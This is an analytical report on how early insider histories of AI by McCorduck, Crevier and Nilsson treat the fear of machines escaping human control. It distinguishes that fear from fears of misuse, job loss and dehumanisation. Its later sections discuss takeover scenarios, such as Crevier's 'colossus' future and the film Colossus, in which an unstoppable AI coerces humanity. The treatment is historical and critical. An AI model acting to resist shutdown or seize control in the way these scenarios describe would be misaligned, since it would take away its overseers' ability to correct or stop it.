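# How Histories of AI Written by Its Participants and Early Chroniclers Treat the Fear of Losing Control

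## The books, their authors and the fears in question

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do what people need intelligence to do, such as prove theorems, play chess or hold a conversation. The field got its name in 1955. Its first histories came from people who had done the research and from *chroniclers*, outside writers who knew the researchers well and interviewed them. This report calls both kinds of book *insider histories*.

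Most readers who want to know what the founders of AI believed, including what they believed about its dangers, will learn it from these books. The worry that thinking machines might surpass their makers and slip out of their control is older than the field. Whether the founders shared it, laughed at it or hardly thought about it is a question of fact, but we learn the answer largely from authors who liked the founders and often worked with them.

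### The field in brief

In August 1955 four men asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of research at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, a young mathematician there, led the group, with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010) reprints parts of their proposal, which rests on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. The meeting ran for six weeks in 1956, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon later became known as the "fathers" of AI.

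Results came more slowly than they had hoped, partly because of the combinatorial explosion. Many early programs searched through possible moves, and the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. Nilsson gives the example of a problem with ten choices at each step and a solution twenty steps away. A program that tried everything would have to generate more than 10<sup>20</sup> possibilities, which would take over 3,000 years at a billion a second. In a 1973 report, the British mathematician James Lighthill named the failure to account for this explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments, and AI research in Britain ran into funding trouble.

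Funding returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists, and with a large Japanese computing project that prompted American and European programmes. In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale warned colleagues at a conference about a coming "AI Winter". The winter did come, and between 1987 and 1989 the American defence research agency DARPA cut its budget for basic AI and a related computing programme from $47 million to $31 million. The boom that began in the 2010s and continues today grew out of neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units.

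### The books and their authors

The earliest of the main texts is Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979). McCorduck was a writer with a degree in English. In *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) writes that she had been around AI since 1960 and came to know all four of its "fathers" personally. Her husband, the computer scientist Joseph Traub, was at Carnegie Mellon, the university of Newell and Simon, until 1979. In 1974 and 1975 she interviewed thirty-six researchers for the book on a grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities. The catalogue record of her papers, SNAC's *McCorduck, Pamela, 1940-* (2016), lists them. They include Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum, two of AI's best-known critics, and I. J. Good, the British mathematician who in 1965 described an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway rise in intelligence that would start once a machine could design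 better machines. McCorduck had therefore interviewed the man who published the strongest version of the fear, so if her book makes little of it, the reason is not lack of access.

McCorduck added a foreword and a long afterword to the second edition, published in 2004. The publisher's page for that edition quotes Simon, who called the book "the most reliable source on the first couple of decades". Simon was a high authority on the subject, but he is also one of the book's heroes.

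Daniel Crevier, who wrote *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* (1993), was closer to the technical work. According to Wikipedia's *Daniel Crevier*, he took a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1974 and founded an imaging company in 1979. He was teaching engineering at the University of Quebec when the book appeared. He too relied on long interviews with the leading figures.

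Nilsson was a full participant in AI research. He joined a group working on learning machines at the Stanford Research Institute in 1961 and later taught at Stanford. He put a version of his history online in 2009, a year before the printed book. The preface calls him an "insider" with fifty years in the field. It also quotes Newell's remark from 1982 that objective histories of AI would come one day but "that time is certainly not yet". Nilsson answers, "Perhaps it is now", although Newell had been thinking of historians of science, not participants like Nilsson.

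Besides these histories, there are memoirs. Simon's autobiography, *Models of My Life*, appeared in 1991, and McCorduck's *This Could Be Important* in 2019. Neural network researchers have also written their own accounts of the years when their method became dominant.

Publication dates probably affect what these authors say about danger. *Machines Who Think* appeared between the British funding trouble and the expert-system boom, Crevier's book in the slump that followed, and Nilsson's shortly before neural networks came to dominate the field. In a slump, an author can answer the fear of runaway machines by pointing out how little the machines can do.

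The books are also not independent sources. The publisher's description in the library record for Crevier's *AI* lists Minsky, Simon, Newell, Raj Reddy and Patrick Winston among his interviewees. All but Winston had already talked to McCorduck. Nilsson was one of her thirty-six interviewees, and he borrows from her. For example, Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's in 1956, remembered Simon walking into class that January and announcing that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. The story appears in *Machines Who Think*, Nilsson repeats it from there thirty years later, and McCorduck uses it as a chapter title in her memoir. All three books rely on Feigenbaum's memory. When several histories agree that nobody at the time was worried, they may also be relying on the same few people.

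### What each kind of source can show

Interviews capture things that nobody wrote down, such as jokes, private doubts and remarks about rivals. McCorduck also interviewed her subjects early, and a web page about her book, *The Edge of Chaos*, describes them as "nearly all in robust middle age" at the time. But interviews depend on memory, and on what the interviewer asks and keeps. In 2006, in remarks that Nilsson quotes, McCarthy traced his interest in AI to a symposium held in September 1948, nearly six decades earlier. It matters little whether he remembered the occasion correctly, but it would matter more whether someone had been afraid in 1956 or only said so later. McCorduck gave her transcripts to Carnegie Mellon University in 1978, so historians can compare what people told her with what she printed.

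A memoir is good evidence of how its author wishes to appear. Simon recalled testing the Logic Theorist by hand before the program existed, with his children holding up note cards in place of the computer's memory. The story is probably true, but it also makes the beginning of machine thought look like a family game. If a founder's memoir leaves out the fear of losing control, we can't tell from the memoir alone whether the founder never felt it or thought it an unbecoming subject.

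A technical history may omit fears because it selects for technical work. Nilsson says he is more interested in ideas and working programs than in personalities. A worry that never became a program has no natural place in such a book, so its absence is only weak evidence that nobody had it.

Documents written at the time are free of hindsight and record what someone was willing to tell a particular reader on a particular date. The Dartmouth proposal lists machines that "improve themselves" among its aims, which is the starting point of Good's later argument, but it raises no question about controlling the result. The proposal reliably shows what the four men put to a foundation in 1955, but it is poor evidence of what they thought in private, because few people emphasize reasons for alarm in a grant application. Later historians can compare all these materials, and some have sharply criticized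 how close insider authors were to their subjects.

### Four fears that are easy to confuse

The *loss-of-control fear* is the fear that machines will surpass people and act against human wishes or in ways people cannot stop. The physician and essayist Lewis Thomas described it in a 1980 column in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which Nilsson quotes at length. Thomas imagined computers smarter than their makers that "will take over and run the place", perhaps for our benefit and later perhaps for their own, and he found the idea close to evil.

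The fear of losing control differs from several related fears. The association Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected to AI in warfare and surveillance. This is a fear of *misuse*, in which the machine does what its owner wants, but the owner wants something harmful. The Luddites, English workers who broke textile machinery in the early nineteenth century, gave their name to the fear of *unemployment*, in which the machine also does what its owner wants, but does it well enough to replace workers. The social critic Theodore Roszak feared *dehumanisation*. He thought people would come to redefine the mind as whatever a computer can imitate, leaving them with "a mechanical caricature" of it.

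Roszak also held that computers could never equal the mind, and his fear depends on this. Thomas's fear depends on machines surpassing the mind, so an author could accept everything Roszak says and conclude that Thomas's fear is unfounded.

A history can look much more attentive to risk than it is if readers treat these fears as one. Weizenbaum is the usual cause of this confusion. He wrote ELIZA, an early conversation program, and then turned against much of the field, arguing that nobody should give computers tasks that demand wisdom. This is a serious charge, but it concerns what people hand over to machines that lack judgment, not machines that rebel or outgrow people. Nilsson nonetheless moves from Weizenbaum to Thomas with the words "Another person who recoiled from the prospect of machines 'taking over'". The word "another" implies that Weizenbaum shared a fear that only Thomas expresses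 in the quoted passages. Anyone counting pages on the dangers of AI would credit the book with several pages on loss of control when, at that point, it has less than one.

Conversely, a reader who sees Weizenbaum's name in a table of contents may assume the whole chapter is about computer ethics and miss a page on takeover. McCorduck's late chapter "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?" asks whether people should create AI at all and reviews Weizenbaum's book. The chapter's title and summary do not show which fear it deals with.

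People also answer one fear with a reply that fits another. "New industries will absorb the workers" may answer the fear of unemployment, but it doesn't answer Thomas's fear. "A computer only does what its programmer tells it" does address his fear, if true, but it wouldn't reassure anyone worried about the programmer.

### The impression and how to test it

McCorduck and Nilsson both open their books with ancient dreams of artificial beings, and Nilsson remarks there that golems, the clay servants of Jewish legend, "were sometimes difficult to control". This device, the *myth frame*, presents AI as the latest stage of an old human dream. It can make the fear of losing control seem as old and as unscientific as the dream, which helps explain the common impression that the authors leave that fear to myth and fiction.

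The tables of contents already give some reason for doubt. McCorduck's chapter on whether anyone should build AI stands near the end of the book, far from the legends, and Nilsson's last chapter has a section on the possible consequences of human-level AI. Readers have not agreed about these books either. Publishers Weekly, reviewing Crevier in 1993, thought he played down the shock of meeting an intelligence greater than our own. The Los Angeles Times, listing the same book as a prize finalist, picked out the questions it raises about machines that become cleverer than people and that nobody can switch off. When Nilsson's history was new, the writer of *Nils Nilsson's AI History*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went through it looking for this very concern, found a passage, and complained that it never spells out what "the risk" is. A general sense of a book's tone will not settle such differences.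 Four questions, put to every book in the same way, do better:

- **Where does the fear appear?** It may be in an opening chapter on legends, in the main narrative, in a chapter on critics or ethics, or in a closing forecast.
- **Who voices it?** A founder, an outside critic, a journalist and a character in a play carry very different weight.
- **Which fear is it?** Many passages that sound like loss of control turn out to be about misuse, jobs or dehumanisation.
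- **What reply does the author give?** An argument is one kind of reply. So are a joke, a "not yet", a change of subject and silence.

Here is an invented passage of the kind a chronicler might write:

In the spring of 1966, a newspaperman watched the robot in Professor Hale's laboratory make its way round a table. He asked what would happen if such a machine became cleverer than Hale and would not let anyone switch it off. Hale pointed out that the robot had needed eleven minutes to get past the table. In the golem legend, the rabbi's neighbours probably worried about much the same thing.

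A journalist voices the fear in the main narrative, in a scene set in a laboratory on a particular day. We never learn whether Hale had thought of it before. It is a fear of losing control because it involves a machine that is cleverer than its maker and resists being switched off. If the journalist had asked whether the police might buy the robot, the fear would be of misuse, and the rest of the scene could stay the same.

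The first part of the reply, Hale's joke, is about the robot of 1966, but the question was about a later and better one. The joke therefore addresses when the danger might arrive and leaves open whether it will. The second part, the author's mention of the golem, doesn't answer the question and makes the newspaperman sound like a frightened villager. The fear came up in the laboratory, and the author brought in the myth only to dismiss it. A quick reader would notice the golem and wrongly count the passage as one more case of fear treated as myth. An author can use myth this way on any page, so a search confined to the opening chapters would miss later examples.

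## Machines Who Think (1979): interviews set in a frame of myth

The habit of introducing AI through golems and talking statues owes much to *Machines Who Think*. On the web page for the 2004 edition, McCorduck quotes a review in *AI Magazine* that credits the book with giving most later histories both their time line and their "larger frame tale". It is therefore relevant to those histories, as well as to her own, how she arrived at that frame and how she used it when writing about people's fear of the machines.

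### A novelist among friends

In July 1973 McCorduck was at Stanford for the summer with her husband, Joseph Traub. She had published two novels and finished a third, and she thought of basing the next on the odd people she knew in AI. According to her memoir, she decided one afternoon, while lying in the shade, that a history would be less work. She would interview a few key people and splice the interviews together. Edward Feigenbaum, whose assistant she had been at Stanford in the 1960s, encouraged her. When she doubted her technical grounding, he told her to worry less about detailed analysis than about "the genealogy of ideas and the personalities involved".

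Feigenbaum also arranged a lunch with John McCarthy, who tried to talk McCorduck out of writing the book. McCarthy thought the field's major ideas had not yet emerged, and suggested that she write about some mathematical project instead. She told him she was "not a woman in search of a project". They talked for nearly four hours before he gave in, saying "it's your time". He seems never to have liked the book, and years later he remarked that the existing histories of computer science weren't very good.

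Her journal entry about the lunch is the best evidence of her mood when she began the book, because she wrote it at the time. She admired McCarthy's "wonderful intelligent optimism". If anyone mentioned a problem that technology had caused, he would answer that there was a technological solution, and she found this "a delightful change from all the congenitally gloomy people I've been around". Before she had interviewed anyone for the book, she was already contrasting a cheerful technologist with gloomy people elsewhere.

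McCorduck's husband, Traub, chaired the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon, and she disliked Pittsburgh. She supposes that Newell, Simon and Raj Reddy went along with her plan partly to keep her busy, so that she wouldn't persuade him to leave. In *Pamela McCorduck*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, she recalled that Simon became a close friend while she was writing. When he walked past her house after work, he would stop for a sherry and an hour or two of talk, mostly about books, music and art. The Simons and the Newells also joined a monthly discussion group in which eight people argued about serious subjects.

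Money was harder to find. McCorduck said in the same interview that the National Science Foundation turned her down as "only a writer", and that a private grant finally came from a donor whose name she did not know. The donor was Edward Fredkin of MIT, a wealthy man who enjoyed backing what he called crackpot ideas. The catalogue of her papers credits the National Endowment for the Humanities, and both may have paid. Fredkin held startling views about machines outgrowing people, but since McCorduck did not know the money was his, it can hardly have made her treat those views more favourably.

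Friendship is the more likely influence. McCorduck writes that she could not judge the scientific importance of her subjects' work, but that they were the most intellectually exciting people she had ever known, and she "easily gave them the benefit of the doubt". Newell, one of those subjects, thought the book went beyond the prefaces and acknowledgments in which scientists usually record their past. But in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1982) he also wrote that it had "no deliberate historiographic pretensions", which fits its subtitle, *A Personal Inquiry into the History and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence*.

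### How the book is built

The book has fourteen chapters in five parts, and McCorduck summarises each chapter in an annotated table of contents. The first, "Brass for Brain", takes its title from a boast by the physicist Lord Kelvin about a machine for calculating tides. In it, McCorduck surveys artificial minds before the twentieth century, "both literary and real", and argues that modern AI is "only the latest, though the most successful, instance of a long Western tradition". Three chapters on philosophy, Alan Turing and models of the brain lead up to the Dartmouth meeting of 1956. Later chapters cover Newell and Simon's programs, games, the critics, robots, language and practical applications.

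The opening survey takes up about 27 of some 356 pages of text. The last part, "The Tensions of Choice", is twice as long and contains chapter 13, "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?", and chapter 14, "Forging the Gods". Not all of it is about danger, but McCorduck clearly thought she had more to say about the large questions after covering the legends.

Part III, "Resistance", is a likely place to look for people who feared AI. In Chapter 8, "Us and Them", McCorduck introduces the critics and speculates about why AI "seems to provoke people to extremes". Her "first extremist" is Mortimer Taube, an American information scientist. He earned the label with *Computers and Common Sense: The Myth of Thinking Machines* (1961), which Bardi (2024) revisits in *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI*. Taube used "myth" to mean a falsehood, while McCorduck used myths to give AI a lineage.

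Chapter 9, "L'Affaire Dreyfus", is about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*. McCorduck presents him as a committed mind that "finds only what it expects to find", and she mentions that a computer beat him at chess. She also says that scientists with the opposite commitment find what they expect to find, which is more even-handed than the rest of the summary suggests.

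In her summaries of Part III, McCorduck names only two critics, Taube and Dreyfus. Both doubted that computers could think, so neither had much reason to worry that AI might succeed too well. This fits her recollection forty years later that the "only adversaries" she and her friends recognised were "the scoffers and the skeptics", who said AI could never be done.

Fear of success is a minor part of the book's story. According to the annotated contents, chapter 7 explains why game-playing computers made IBM "so nervous". In a talk at an international AI conference in 1977, McCorduck explained that an IBM programmer's chess program had attracted publicity, and the company worried that customers would find intelligent machines too threatening to buy. In the summary of chapter 10, the robot Shakey rolls "into the hearts and fears of millions" thanks to "scurrilous publicity", presumably the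 *Life* magazine article by Darrach (1970). The fear in these episodes is that of customers and magazine readers, but we learn about it from a company that wanted to sell computers and an author who thought a journalist had misled the public.

### The Hellenic and Hebraic attitudes

McCorduck divides attitudes toward artificial minds into the *Hellenic*, which welcomes them, and the *Hebraic*, which finds them wicked. She admits in a footnote to the memoir that she borrowed the terms from Matthew Arnold's *Culture and Anarchy* (1869) and then forgot for years that she had. Arnold, an English critic, contrasted a Greek love of seeing things clearly with a Hebrew concern for right conduct, and wanted more balance between them. McCorduck uses the terms more simply, for accepting or rejecting artificial minds.

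McCorduck gives her examples in the 1977 talk. In Homer's *Iliad*, Hephaestus, the lame god of metalwork, makes golden attendants that look like young women. They can think and speak, and they help him walk and work in his forge. In McCorduck's chronology, Moses brought the Second Commandment, which bans graven images, down from Mount Sinai at about the same time. On the Hebraic view, anyone who builds an artificial mind trespasses on God's territory. McCorduck says that people who hold this view consider the whole idea "fraudulent, wicked, and even blasphemous".

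She then gives examples that complicate the scheme. Ramon Lull, a thirteenth-century Christian mystic, went to convert the Muslims, learned from them about a thinking machine called a *zairja*, and came home to design his own, which would apply reason to every subject. According to legend, the theologian Albertus Magnus had a talking brass head that so offended his pupil Thomas Aquinas that Aquinas burned it when Albertus died, though McCorduck points out that Albertus outlived Aquinas by about six years. A rabbi, Loew of Prague, created the golem, and several scientists in AI and cybernetics came from families that claimed descent from him. Because devout people appear on both sides, she calls the distinction "arbitrary" in the actual practice of AI.

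McCorduck comes closest to the fear of losing control when she discusses imaginative literature, where she thinks the Hebraic attitude has usually prevailed. She says later writers have mostly been pessimistic about the future of people alongside artificial intelligences that are "by definition smarter, faster, and immune to human frailties". She doesn't know whether to count the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) as pessimistic or optimistic. In it, a paternal machine intelligence does things for our own good and even makes us like it. The story is the talk's best example of loss of control, although in her telling nobody blasphemes, no machine rebels, and people are content.

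### Does the label answer the objection?

One worry is that a machine much cleverer than its makers might pursue aims of its own, and that they might be unable to stop it. If we call this worry a Hebraic attitude, we learn that people have felt something similar for a very long time. But that history need not make anyone less worried, because it gives no reason to think that the machine would lack such aims or that its makers could stop it.

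If the fear is suspect because it descends from the Second Commandment, then the enthusiasm is equally suspect, because it descends from a story about a god with golden servants. McCorduck seems to have seen this. In the 1977 talk she offers a choice of adjectives for each attitude, "depending on your inclination". The Hellenic one may be "positive, or progressive, or irresponsible", and the Hebraic one "negative, or backward, or responsible". She would not have included "responsible" if she had meant the label as a refutation.

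The bigger problem with the "Hebraic" label is that it covers several different objections. "Fraudulent" is close to Taube's charge that the machines do not really think. "Blasphemous" is a charge against the maker, and would apply even if the machine were perfectly obedient. "Wicked" could mean almost anything. In her memoir, McCorduck adds the fear of losing control when she traces the Hebraic attitude through tales of "creations gone rogue", including the golem, Frankenstein's monster and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Because the label covers both blasphemy and loss of control, a reader who dismisses the first concern may also dismiss the second.

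The tales don't sort as neatly as the names suggest, either, because Greek stories as well as biblical ones give reasons to fear artificial beings. The Sorcerer's Apprentice enchants a household object to fetch water, then finds he doesn't know how to stop it. The story is purely about control, with no offended god, and it is Greek. The oldest surviving version is by Lucian, who wrote in the second century AD. Greek myth also has Pandora, whom Hephaestus himself made on the orders of Zeus, and who brought misery to mankind.

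Some versions of the fear don't depend on religion. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a newspaper that machines were evolving and would one day dominate people, and that people should destroy them all. He was probably half joking, but his argument drew on Darwin. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on religion either. A critic can deny that machines will design better machines, or that a runaway would follow, but calling the fear "Hebraic" doesn't refute either claim.

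McCorduck overstated this point in 1977 when she told the conference that "no opponent of artificial intelligence" had failed to express shock at human blasphemy. Yet in the same talk, to show that the opponents were not all cranks, she named the mathematician John von Neumann, who doubted that computers would ever be able to think.

McCorduck also gave up one of the easiest reassurances. People who want to calm fears about computers often cite Ada Lovelace, the Victorian mathematician who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, for the idea that machines can do only what we tell them. McCorduck said that Lovelace had also left open whether the engine could think until somebody built one and tried it. This helps the case for machine intelligence, but someone who argues that machines may one day really think can't dismiss the fear of them by saying that they will only follow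 orders. McCorduck needed a different answer to that fear, and labeling the people who felt it does not provide one.

### The case for the device

McCorduck still had good reasons to use the pair. The researchers she interviewed had built programs that played chess, proved theorems and answered questions in narrow domains. These programs threatened hardly anyone, yet some critics were furious. A historian has to explain that anger, and the weakness of the programs makes it harder to explain. An ancient taboo might explain it. The Hebraic attitude is at least a plausible account of why AI "seems to provoke people to extremes", and it should be judged as psychology, not as a forecast.

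Explaining where a belief comes from can also sometimes weaken it. McCarthy made an argument of this sort to McCorduck several times, calling it "the literary problem". As she retold it on the Lex Fridman Podcast, stories conventionally have a hero and a villain, and the hero is usually human, so the machine becomes the villain. This ought to reduce the fear of someone who fears machines only because they are villains in books. Authors would have written the stories that way whether or not real machines were dangerous, so the number of such stories is not evidence of either danger or safety. Nor does the argument answer anyone who argues from premises, as Good did. McCarthy apparently wanted it to prove more than it could. McCorduck remembered him adding that "that's just not the way it's going to be", which is a prediction and needs its own evidence.

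The frame was unflattering to the researchers. McCorduck treated them as people driven by an old wish and scrutinized them as she did their critics. At the 1977 conference, she told an audience that included some pioneers of the 1950s that their field descended from mystics and brazen heads. If they found lunacy among the forerunners, she said, they "had better admit that it is our very own". Feigenbaum later told her that when the book came out he had thought the opening material was baloney. It took him ten years to change his mind.

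The mythic frame also kept the objection in the story, whereas a history of working programs alone could have left fear out. McCorduck said that the two attitudes had existed with "equal duration and intensity" and showed "no sign of abating", so her readers at least learned that the enthusiasts had always had opponents.

But McCorduck, not the people she interviewed, supplied the mythic frame. When Lex Fridman asked whether the founders had felt a wish to forge the gods, she answered, "For those guys, I don't think so." She said Newell and Simon wanted to simulate human thinking, and Minsky thought the project was "a really cool thing to do". McCorduck had studied English and was teaching it at the University of Pittsburgh, and she writes in her memoir that she thought a story running from Homer to the computer would captivate her colleagues there. The legends in *Machines Who Think* are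 therefore evidence of what she thought would interest literary readers, but they show very little about what the founders hoped for or feared.

### The last two chapters

In the annotated contents, McCorduck's entry for chapter 13 opens with the question of whether AI can really be created, followed by "If it can, should it?" The second question is pressing only for someone who thinks AI may be possible, so the fear of losing control would fit here. But McCorduck also reviews Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* and the responses to it in this chapter, so she could easily spend most of it on his worry about handing judgment over to machines rather than on machines that surpass us.

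In *If a machine learns to think, what will it have in mind?* (1984), a reviewer in Christianity Today wrote that Weizenbaum "at least" raised some crucial questions, unlike McCorduck, who was "head cheerleader" for the general public. This is unfair, since she had given a whole chapter to whether AI ought to exist, though it might be fairer to complain that she got past the question too easily. The review also fits awkwardly into her scheme. Although it appeared in a Christian magazine, its comparison of the two writers centred on whether people are more than mere rationality and did not mention graven images. This is nearer to the fear of dehumanisation than to a charge of blasphemy.

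The title of chapter 14, "Forging the Gods", recalls Hephaestus at his forge, and "forging" also means counterfeiting. McCorduck's summary is mostly about what AI can teach us about ourselves, though the title suggests a chapter about beings greater than us. She says she appraises AI's central scientific claim, which is that AI shows how a physical system can embody symbols and that this is a key to understanding the mind, as evolution was to understanding biology. She then describes AI as a bridge between science and art that tells us startling things about ourselves. Only the last sentence of the summary, "Speculates as to future directions", looks ahead.

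McCorduck was not proud of the chapter afterwards. On the Lex Fridman Podcast she called it "very wishy washy, frankly", and explained that when she finished the book she still didn't know whether the researchers would succeed. An author who is unsure whether AI will work can put off the question of whether it will stay under control. Her memoir gives a slightly different account. In it, she and her friends took it for granted that AI would come one day, though success was "very far off", and they thought its arrival would be "an excellent thing", because more intelligence seemed to them like more virtue. On either account, she had little reason to dwell on control.

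Weizenbaum is the only person McCorduck names in her summaries of these two chapters. The summaries don't show whether Fredkin, Minsky or McCarthy talks in the chapters about machines surpassing people, or how she replies. We do know that McCarthy's position combined the literary problem with the confidence, which McCorduck recorded in 1973, that any trouble technology caused would have a technological solution. That confidence at least addresses the fear of losing control, but it assumes that people would still be able to apply the solution.

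Fredkin accepted that machines would overtake us. According to the memoir, in the 1970s he expected mature AIs to find people dull and perhaps keep them as pets. Kurzweil (2001), in *Turing's Prophecy*, quotes him more fully, though it is uncertain whether Fredkin said these words to McCorduck. Fredkin says it doesn't make him feel bad that machines dig ditches better than people do and cranes lift more. Intellectuals now face an "intellectual steam hammer" and feel threatened, he says, but "they needn't be", because the idea that we must be the best in the universe is far-fetched.

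This is a good answer to hurt pride but not to the fear of losing control, because a crane is stronger than its operator and still stops when the operator pulls the lever. Fredkin's other comparison, of people to pets, is more revealing. A pet may be comfortable and even loved, but somebody else decides when it goes out. He seems to have seen that people might end up in that position and been fairly relaxed about it.

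### The four questions

The answers differ from one part of the book to another, so it is easiest to set them out by chapter.

| Where | Who voices it | Which fear | McCorduck's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1, legends and early automata | Storytellers and religious tradition | Sacrilege, mixed with creations that run wild | She names the attitude and shows how old it is |
| Chapter 7, games | IBM, on behalf of its customers | A vague threat from intelligent machines | She explains the company's nerves |
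| Chapters 8 and 9, the critics | Taube and Dreyfus | None of the four; they doubt that AI can work | She looks into the critics' motives and commitments |
| Chapter 10, robots | The press and its readers | Alarm at a robot that thinks | She blames "scurrilous publicity" |
| Chapter 13, ethics | Weizenbaum, and McCorduck herself when she asks "should it?" | Mainly the surrender of human judgment | She reviews his book and the responses to it |
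| Chapter 14, the future | Nobody whom the summary names | Open | She hedges about whether AI will succeed |

McCorduck takes up the fear of losing control in chapter 13, which begins some three hundred pages after the legends, so her book doesn't fit the common impression that insider histories leave the fear to myth and fiction. That impression is more accurate about how she explains the fear, because her one general account of why people recoil from thinking machines, the Hebraic attitude, comes directly from the myths.

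Her annotated table of contents includes no named person who expects AI to work and is worried for that very reason. Good, whom she had interviewed, was an obvious candidate, but he is not mentioned there.

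## Crevier's three futures and other chronicles of the 1980s and early 1990s

Daniel Crevier expected AI to succeed, and he closed his 1993 history, *AI*, by asking what would then happen to people. McCorduck had hedged at the same point in her book fourteen years earlier, but Crevier described three futures, including one in which machines take over the planet.

Crevier's MIT doctorate made him a better judge of the technical work than McCorduck. Perry (2009), who reviewed the book for the magazine *Cryonics*, mentions that Crevier and Minsky, Crevier's most famous interviewee, both belonged to Alcor, an organisation that freezes people after death in the hope that later generations can revive them. Perry doesn't say when Crevier joined. But anyone who makes that arrangement is counting on far more advanced technology, and has a personal reason to hope that whoever is in charge by then will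 treat them well.

### A history of missed dates

Crevier defends the founders' early hopes, writing that there were "plausible reasons in AI's early years for believing in its rapid progress". One early success was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which tried different strategies in repeated games against itself until it regularly beat Samuel. But Crevier also writes in his preface that the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s were no use beyond "carefully simplified problems in restricted areas". Muehlhauser (2016), who searched histories of AI for old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes this passage. At the end of the 1970s, Crevier thought, "the intelligent machine seemed no closer than at the end of the 1960s".

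Older researchers realised during the 1970s that their schedule "had been way ahead of reality", and when funding returned in the early 1980s some of them warned younger colleagues not to overclaim. The boom collapsed anyway, but Crevier still took thinking machines seriously. Hardware and programming had both improved, and in 1988 a chess program reached the level of an international grandmaster. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his book, Crevier predicted that computers would be able to reason with common sense by about 2020, which turned out to be a fairly good guess.

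Even after thirty years of missed predictions, Crevier seems not to have told anxious readers that they could worry later. He treated the missed dates as mistakes about timing, which would not reassure someone who worries about what happens when the machines arrive.

### Colossus, Big Brother and bliss

Perry describes the three scenarios in the last chapter. In the "colossus" scenario, advanced AIs take over the planet, and people either become completely dependent on them, "like lab animals", or are eliminated. In the "big brother" scenario, which Perry calls "less draconian but nevertheless worrisome", AIs severely compromise privacy and restrict how people live and what they may choose. In the "blissful" scenario, the benefits outweigh the harm, and people might even become "immortal and godlike" through brain implants or by uploading their minds into computers.

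Crevier's image of humans as laboratory animals, which he placed alongside extermination, is less comfortable than Fredkin's image of them as pets. Both put humans under the machines' control, but an owner usually wants a pet to be happy, whereas a laboratory keeps animals for its own purposes.

The Big Brother scenario is harder to classify. Big Brother is the ruler in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the ruling Party controls the telescreens that watch everybody. Readers who know the novel will probably take Crevier's scenario to be about governments using AI against their own people, which is misuse. In Perry's summary, though, the AIs do the intruding and no ruler appears. The remedy depends on which Crevier meant. Voters can try to replace a government that spies on them, but a new government wouldn't help if it couldn't restrain the AIs.

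Crevier gave no probabilities. Perry says that he "cautiously refrains from expressing any firm conclusions" about which of the three futures is likely, or about a fourth possibility, in which AI never achieves what was promised. Perry has no doubt that Crevier sympathized with the optimists, and says he believed AI would bring "untold benefits if handled correctly". Meeting that condition is most of the problem, because people would have to do it before the colossus scenario began, after which they would no longer have control. Perry doesn't mention any advice from Crevier on how to handle AI correctly.

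The list is hard to use because it gives no probabilities. Crevier could have divided the good futures as finely as the bad ones, so listing two bad futures and one good one doesn't make a bad future twice as likely. The scenarios may also overlap. People who depended completely on machines might have excellent health, long lives and no work to do, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that was colossus or bliss. The order probably affects readers too, since they finish on immortality just after reading about extermination.

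Crevier's refusal to choose may help explain why Publishers Weekly and the Los Angeles Times disagreed about how seriously he took the danger. Both can be right, because his history is mostly about researchers and their programs and turns to the danger at the end.

### What the film adds to the forecast

The name "colossus" comes from a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones and its 1970 film adaptation. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a series of plot summaries, describes how Dr Charles Forbin builds a supercomputer to control all of America's defences during the Cold War, hoping that its superior intelligence will prevent a nuclear attack. In the film, the builders seal Colossus inside a mountain with its own power supply so that no enemy can tamper with it. Colossus then teams up with its Soviet counterpart, and the two use their missiles to make people obey, with Colossus promising the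 world peace in return.

This is a better story about control than the golem or Frankenstein because Colossus follows its instructions. Its makers told it to prevent war, and it does so by taking command of everyone who could start one. They can't switch it off because they deliberately built it so that nobody could. Some later readers treated the plot as a serious account of how things might go wrong. In 2001 Jim Fehlinger wrote to a mailing list that the film showed "an accidental Singularity", meaning a runaway rise in machine intelligence that neither Forbin nor the government had planned. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Colossus and the Singularity*, replied that the directors of the Singularity Institute, which he had helped to found, had just watched it.

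Still, a film can't be evidence for a forecast. We can find out how much Crevier borrowed by removing the name and looking at what is left. The colossus scenario requires that machines become cleverer than people, that people be unable to switch them off, and that the machines pursue something people don't want.

The Los Angeles Times quotes Crevier's book as saying that machines "will eventually excel us in intelligence", a claim that didn't depend on the film. He could support it with a predicted date for machines to have common sense and a record of real advances. The newspaper also mentions computer programs that already reproduced, evolved and did things nobody expected. None of this proves that machines will overtake people, but the argument is based on computers as they were in 1993.

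The claim about switching the machines off could rest on the film or on ordinary dependence. The Los Angeles Times refers to "the impossibility of pulling the plug", which sounds like Forbin's computer, sealed inside its mountain. But if hospitals, banks and power stations all came to run on one system, people could turn it off only by accepting a disaster, so in practice they wouldn't. This could happen even if the machine had no wishes and nobody had sealed it in.

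Crevier's scenario is weak on the machines' goals. The newspaper and trade reviewers and Perry report no argument from him about what goals very intelligent machines would have. Readers who have seen the film can fill the gap from memory, but Colossus behaves as it does because it has a particular job and many missiles. It isn't obvious why an AI that diagnosed illnesses or traded shares would treat people as lab animals. On this point, Crevier probably does rely on the story.

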